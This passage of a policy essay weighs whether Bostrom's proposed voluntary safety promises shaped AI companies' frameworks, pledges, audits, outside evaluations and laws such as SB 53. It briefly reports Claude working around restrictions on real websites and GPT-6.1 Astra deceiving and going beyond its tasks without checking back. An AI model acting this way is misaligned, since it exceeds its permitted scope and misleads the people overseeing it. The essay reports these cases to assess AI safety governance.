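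Sharing a practice doesn't ensure that anyone will adopt it, and Bostrom offers no mechanism for adoption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his "Race to the Top", companies copy responsible practices to avoid losing staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in it. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible where talented staff are scarce. He admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

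### Restricting experiments

Bostrom wanted capability control for experiments that might set off a runaway rise in intelligence. Anthropic recently used it for a more ordinary reason. In October 2026 the company reported that its AI model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

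This is capability control in the book's sense, because it limits what the system can reach without changing its goals. But Anthropic imposed it after the fact, and mainly to protect other people's websites. Bostrom was worried about an accident that no later response could undo.

Amodei comes closer to that worry when he proposes legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily. A speed limit would restrict the research programme itself, which is more than Bostrom asked for.

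### From Washington to Seoul to Paris

Companies have made several joint safety pledges since 2023, all more specific than the one Bostrom requested. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release with help from outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their systems could do. They did not name any level of danger at which they would stop.

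In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a conditional promise rather than a general pledge. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. But each company would choose its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting them high.

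The Paris Call of November 2026 explicitly builds on the Seoul commitments but has no equivalent rule. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The developers promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", but don't say what would trigger a shutdown. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies both commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but leave the form largely open. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

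*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The complaint is mostly fair, but one clause provides for a judge other than the developer, which both Bostrom's proposal and the Seoul text lack. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this requires depends on the standards the authorities adopt.

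### What the safety frameworks promise

The most detailed conditional promises are in companies' safety frameworks, documents that specify which AI capabilities trigger which precautions. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

One trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is close to the sign of danger that Bostrom had in mind. It applies when AI could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, the gain would have to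 be about 81-fold.

Once a model reaches this point, Anthropic promises, among other things, to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, complete ambitious security projects, and publish a report on the risks, reviewed by at least one outside expert. So the policy has a trigger and precautions, which Bostrom's promise lacked. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' AI already poses.

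Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly. The main changes since the start of 2025 go in both directions:

| Revision | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | New threshold for AI that could help states build weapons of mass destruction | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
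| February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No more promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| April 2026 | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| July 2026 | Public notice whenever the company withholds part of a report | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

The July revision also specifies that the research trigger's doubling condition is not met if AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Bostrom's vagueness was therefore at least partly due to the difficulty of defining this event, which a company with years of practice and direct access to the systems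 still struggles to do.

The most important change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

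Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It must also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such a case and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Suppose Anthropic needs six months to make a model safe. It must wait if no rival will have anything similar for a year, but it has no obligation to wait if a careless rival is three months behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

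The commitment to wait is thus missing where the race dynamic is worst. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also predicts that a developer will use its lead for safety work and stop that work when the lead runs out, so the promise adds little to what a developer would already do out of self-interest.

Reactions to the rewrite were mixed. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reacted rather negatively at first but noted that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protections. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" but preferred that it do so openly rather than quietly break them. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter rejected the idea that the old promise had always depended on rivals, arguing that Anthropic could have said so directly in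 the policy if that had been the intention.

The commenter is right about the old promise to pause. Anthropic has made that harder part of its promise depend on what its competitors do. But Bostrom asked developers only to "ramp up safety", and Anthropic still plans to do that whatever its rivals do.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow their safety commitments to depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether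 others adopt similar ones. It tightened the framework in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending safety reviews to some large-scale uses of AI inside the company.

The promise Bostrom proposed makes no exception for cases where rivals don't slow down, perhaps because it was too vague to need one. Such an exception would be a serious problem for any promise of this kind, because superintelligence is most likely to look imminent when several companies are close to building it, which is also when each has the best excuse not to slow down.

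### The antitrust problem

If no company will slow down alone, they could discuss slowing down together, but American competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

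In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The legal risk probably differs across Bostrom's requests. Companies can all offer customers safer products by sharing a way of testing models, but an agreement to hold back models makes customers wait. A published framework might avoid the legal risk if each company watches its rivals' safety measures and then decides alone. But the subscribers' complaint is about public statements. If they win, a company could face legal trouble merely for announcing that it would slow down if others did, even though such announcements could make restraint possible.

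### Did any of this come from Bostrom?

The later promises resemble Bostrom's proposal in many ways, but that is weak evidence that they came from it. Promising to do more if the danger grows is obvious enough that people could easily arrive at it independently. The frameworks also lack the kind of shared wording that links the common good principle to the Asilomar list. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the Paris Call mentions Bostrom, though the Paris Call names several predecessors, including the Seoul commitments.

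The strongest claim of influence is in *AI*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to a national assessment of British research. It credits the book and related work at Bostrom's institute with leading to "new commercial and non-commercial policy on safety standards". The evidence for the book's reach is good. It had sold more than 250,000 copies and appeared in 31 languages, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed it. The evidence about company policy is much weaker, and universities have a financial reason to present their impact generously in such submissions.

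For DeepMind, Oxford cites a talk that Bostrom gave there in September 2014 and a joint paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. These show contact and cooperation on research, but not a change of policy. For OpenAI, it cites a 2020 report on how developers can back up their claims about safety. OpenAI said it would adopt several of the report's recommendations, so the report did affect the company's plans. But the recommendations concern matters such as outside audits and incident reporting, and nothing in the case study connects them to Bostrom's paragraph. According to the case study, the institute's contributors to the report were led by Miles Brundage, the researcher who doubted Bostrom's race model. The institute's own staff list shows that he left in August 2018.

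DeepMind's founders may also have influenced Bostrom. He thanks all three for comments on his article about openness. One of them, Demis Hassabis, made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google, in a deal announced in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out. Hassabis said that he and his co-founders had "felt this for a long time".

The best candidate for a direct link is Holden Karnofsky, who was head of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Oxford reports that he named *Superintelligence* among the reasons he came to think the risk important. In 2024 he published a paper in favour of "if-then commitments", another name for conditional safety promises, and he later went to work on Anthropic's policy. So at least one person who helped to shape a safety framework credits Bostrom's book with changing his mind about the danger, though not with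 the idea of a conditional promise.

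## Whether a voluntary promise changes what developers do

Bostrom's case for asking researchers to make statements rests on one remark on page 259, that pious words are not enough, "but where the mouth goeth, the mind might gradually follow." He gives no evidence for this and does not explain how it would happen.

Taken literally, Bostrom's claim is that people who keep saying they care about safety will come to care about it. The best evidence would be a developer making a sacrifice for safety that it would not have made before. Bostrom's example on page 258 provides a test, in which a project learns after heavy investment that another design would be safer. A developer that had come to care about safety would start again with the safer design.

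A statement could also help without changing anyone's mind. If researchers in a field talk openly about safety, people who already care about it may be more eager to join. To confirm this, someone would have to track who joins and leaves each laboratory and whether that affects what it builds. A statement could also give outsiders a standard to hold developers to. If so, there should be examples of developers changing their plans because someone reminded them of their promises.

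### Norms and rules

In his review of the book, Brundage complained that Bostrom does not say how to make research cultures more safety-conscious. Baum (2017) addresses that problem in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishing extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward researchers regardless of what they want, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to build safe AI. Laws and funding conditions are extrinsic. Intrinsic measures include cultivating social norms, choosing messengers researchers respect, and stigmatizing careless work. The statements Bostrom asks for are all intrinsic measures.

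Baum argues that a rule's success can depend on how people feel about it. Laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. But a constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, because it would turn the act into a protest. An AI law that researchers consider ignorant or hostile could backfire in the same way, so it helps to build support for safety first.

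The dog example also shows when a norm is likely to fail. Cleaning up takes the owner little effort, and the neighbours can see who doesn't do it. A company that delays a valuable model may lose a great deal, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it has taken the precautions it promised.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, is more pessimistic. He counts at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, many of them resembling the principles of medical ethics. But he thinks medical principles work because of four conditions that AI development lacks:

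- **Common aims and duties.** Doctors must put the patient's interests first. Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has built up detailed norms over centuries, often after scandals. Abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study, for example, helped bring about an American research law in 1974.
- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, licensing schemes and professional boards turn medical principles into rules for particular cases.
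- **Accountability.** Medicine has strong legal and professional ways of dealing with people who break the rules.

Mittelstadt also warns that vague principles can hide disagreement, and that companies' declarations give lawmakers a reason not to regulate. If he is right, a norm could delay the laws that Bostrom wanted to come after it.

His argument works well against the vague common good principle, but less well against promises about the control problem. A bank that buys software to reject loan applicants has different interests from the applicants, but a developer who loses control of a superintelligence is among the victims. So developers and the public share at least one aim, although in the race model this doesn't stop evenly matched teams from skimping on safety.

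### Reading a code and signing a pledge

The most direct experiment on software developers found no significant effect of a code of ethics on their decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professionals 11 short dilemmas, drawn mostly from real cases. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and saw a short version of it. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals.

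One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards was willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of real consequences may work better than a code of ethics. But they did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already be more scrupulous.

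A limitation that matters more for Bostrom's claim is that the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no ethical message at all. Participants who weren't shown the code read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. Several earlier studies in other fields found that codes reduce unethical decisions, while others found no effect. The participants in this experiment also made no promises. Bostrom wanted researchers to speak for themselves, which may affect them more than reading someone else's rules.

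There is some evidence that a voluntary promise changes what developers do. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Hypocrisy Trap* describes a technique in which people first advocate something in public, perhaps by signing a petition, and then recall times when they failed to do it. The conflict threatens their self-image, and when the technique works, they resolve it by behaving better. In 1992 the psychologist Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues tried this on swimmers at a Californian university during a water shortage. Those who signed a poster urging shorter showers and also answered questions about their own habits showered for about 220 seconds on average, compared with about 250 for those who only signed and about 300 for those who did neither.

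Decisions about showering are very different from decisions about frontier AI models, but the result supports a cautious version of Bostrom's claim. Speaking in support of a norm seems to help most when someone then reminds the speaker of their lapses. For AI companies, the reminder usually comes from a critic, a journalist or a former employee.

Such reminders also carry a risk. Critch (2024), in *Reformative Hypocrisy, and Paying Close Enough Attention to Selectively Reward It*, points out that people often accuse AI laboratories of hypocrisy when they admit that their technology could cause human extinction. He thinks some hypocrisy of this kind is a step towards reform and that attacking it can do harm. A company can escape the charge by lowering its stated standards instead of improving its conduct, so critics do better to object to its failure to keep a promise than to the promise itself.

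### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists provide the best precedent for a voluntary promise that held. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee was worried, among other things, about giving bacteria genes from tumour viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the Future of Life Institute later drew up its AI principles, and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment.

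In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this approach and made them a condition of its funding. The norm went from voluntary to official, the order Bostrom would later recommend, in about two years. Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the resulting clones.

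The biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Their pause lasted about seven months, few companies had money at stake, and many of the laboratories depended on the same public funder, which could later enforce the rules. AI companies pay for their own research and compete for customers. They also cannot count on a short pause, since nobody knows how long the control problem will take to solve. The precedent shows that scientists can restrain themselves before any law requires it, but under much easier conditions than Bostrom expected.

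### Checking the promises made to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest audit of AI companies' promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments, which companies made from 2023 onwards, into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

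The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right. Nobody scored above 66.7%, so even if the other five companies had all reached that level the average would be 20.8%.)

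These scores measure published evidence, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Some high scores are also less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that generate neither passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

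The audit cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may score higher because they made the promises in earnest, because they were already the most safety-minded, or because they publish more. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months on what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

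### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made its most relevant promise separately from the White House commitments. In July 2023 the company announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, which Bostrom calls the control problem. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. It said it would spread the work across its research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI still had the highest score in the audit, which covered the period through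 the end of 2024.

This promise had a number, a deadline and a purpose, so it was far more specific than anything Bostrom asked for. But OpenAI had not said how it would calculate the 20% or how much the team would get each year, and outsiders could not inspect its accounts. The promise may have helped to recruit people who cared about safety, but some of them left when they thought the company had stopped keeping it, including Leike, who joined Anthropic. Losing researchers to a rival harms a company, but that did not stop OpenAI from disbanding the team.

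### Restraint and risk in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. OpenAI gave up something of obvious commercial value by withholding the model. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help.

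This is the closest case so far to the choice on page 258, but OpenAI dropped only one model, not the approach behind it, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would also have disliked the model's faults, because businesses want an AI agent that tells the truth and keeps to its task when it uses their software. OpenAI's published standards may have helped its safety staff argue for the decision, but a company that cared only about its reputation might have decided the same way. A model that was dangerous in a way its users didn't notice would be a better test.

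Anthropic's safety record in 2026 is also hard to credit to its promises because its models may have been too limited to cause catastrophic harm. In August the company reported that the risk of such harm from misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

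If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will probably rise as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the company's internal report, so their check was fairly light. But they were able to criticise that report because Anthropic had promised regular risk reports, which is some evidence that a promise can give outsiders a standard to use.

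The same August report disclosed a serious lapse in Anthropic's use of filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A company can fail to apply a safeguard for 11 months without any outsider noticing, although Anthropic's promise to publish risk reports did bring this failure to light.

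METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears on Bostrom's promise to do more once superintelligence looks imminent. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. They could not be certain even with extensive access to internal data, and a developer reluctant to act on its promise can use that uncertainty to avoid doing so.

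### Who checks?

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to that of employees, so that they could verify its safety commitments. The company acted quickly, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had begun to receive nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analyses.

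A developer can still remove confidential information from outside evaluators' reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bostrom would have some sympathy with that, given his worries about openness, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

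Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and is socially close to the people it assesses. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. It can report failures and embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot force the company to do anything. Amodei compared METR to a bank supervisor, and Gyges is right that its authority is nothing like that. METR's oversight is still much better than the White House commitments, which came with no monitoring.

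### From promise to law

Governments have started to impose safety requirements on AI developers by law. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks. In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

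| Promise | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | Required, and the developer must publish and follow it | Required of those who sign the code's safety chapter |
| Report serious incidents | Required | Required by the Act |
| Bring in outside evaluators | Developer must disclose how far it uses them | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Stop if the risk is too high | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | Those who sign may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable |
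| Share the benefits with humanity | No | No |

These laws give legal force to several promises that began as voluntary, but they leave companies a lot of control over what they have promised. A developer in California writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic has a separate document for complying with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, it could therefore drop its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

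California's penalties are much smaller than the European Union's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The European Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and this power began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

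Mittelstadt's fear that promises would replace regulation has thus not come true in either place, though the promises may have made the regulation milder. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed one that mostly requires companies to do what the leading developers were already doing. That law may not last in its present form. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

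Bostrom wrote on page 254 that voluntary commitments to the common good principle and the windfall clause could later become "law and treaty", but neither has. The closest provision in SB 53 is a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that depends on future funding and would share computing power but no profits. The safety promises have gone much further into law, although Bostrom made no such forecast for them.
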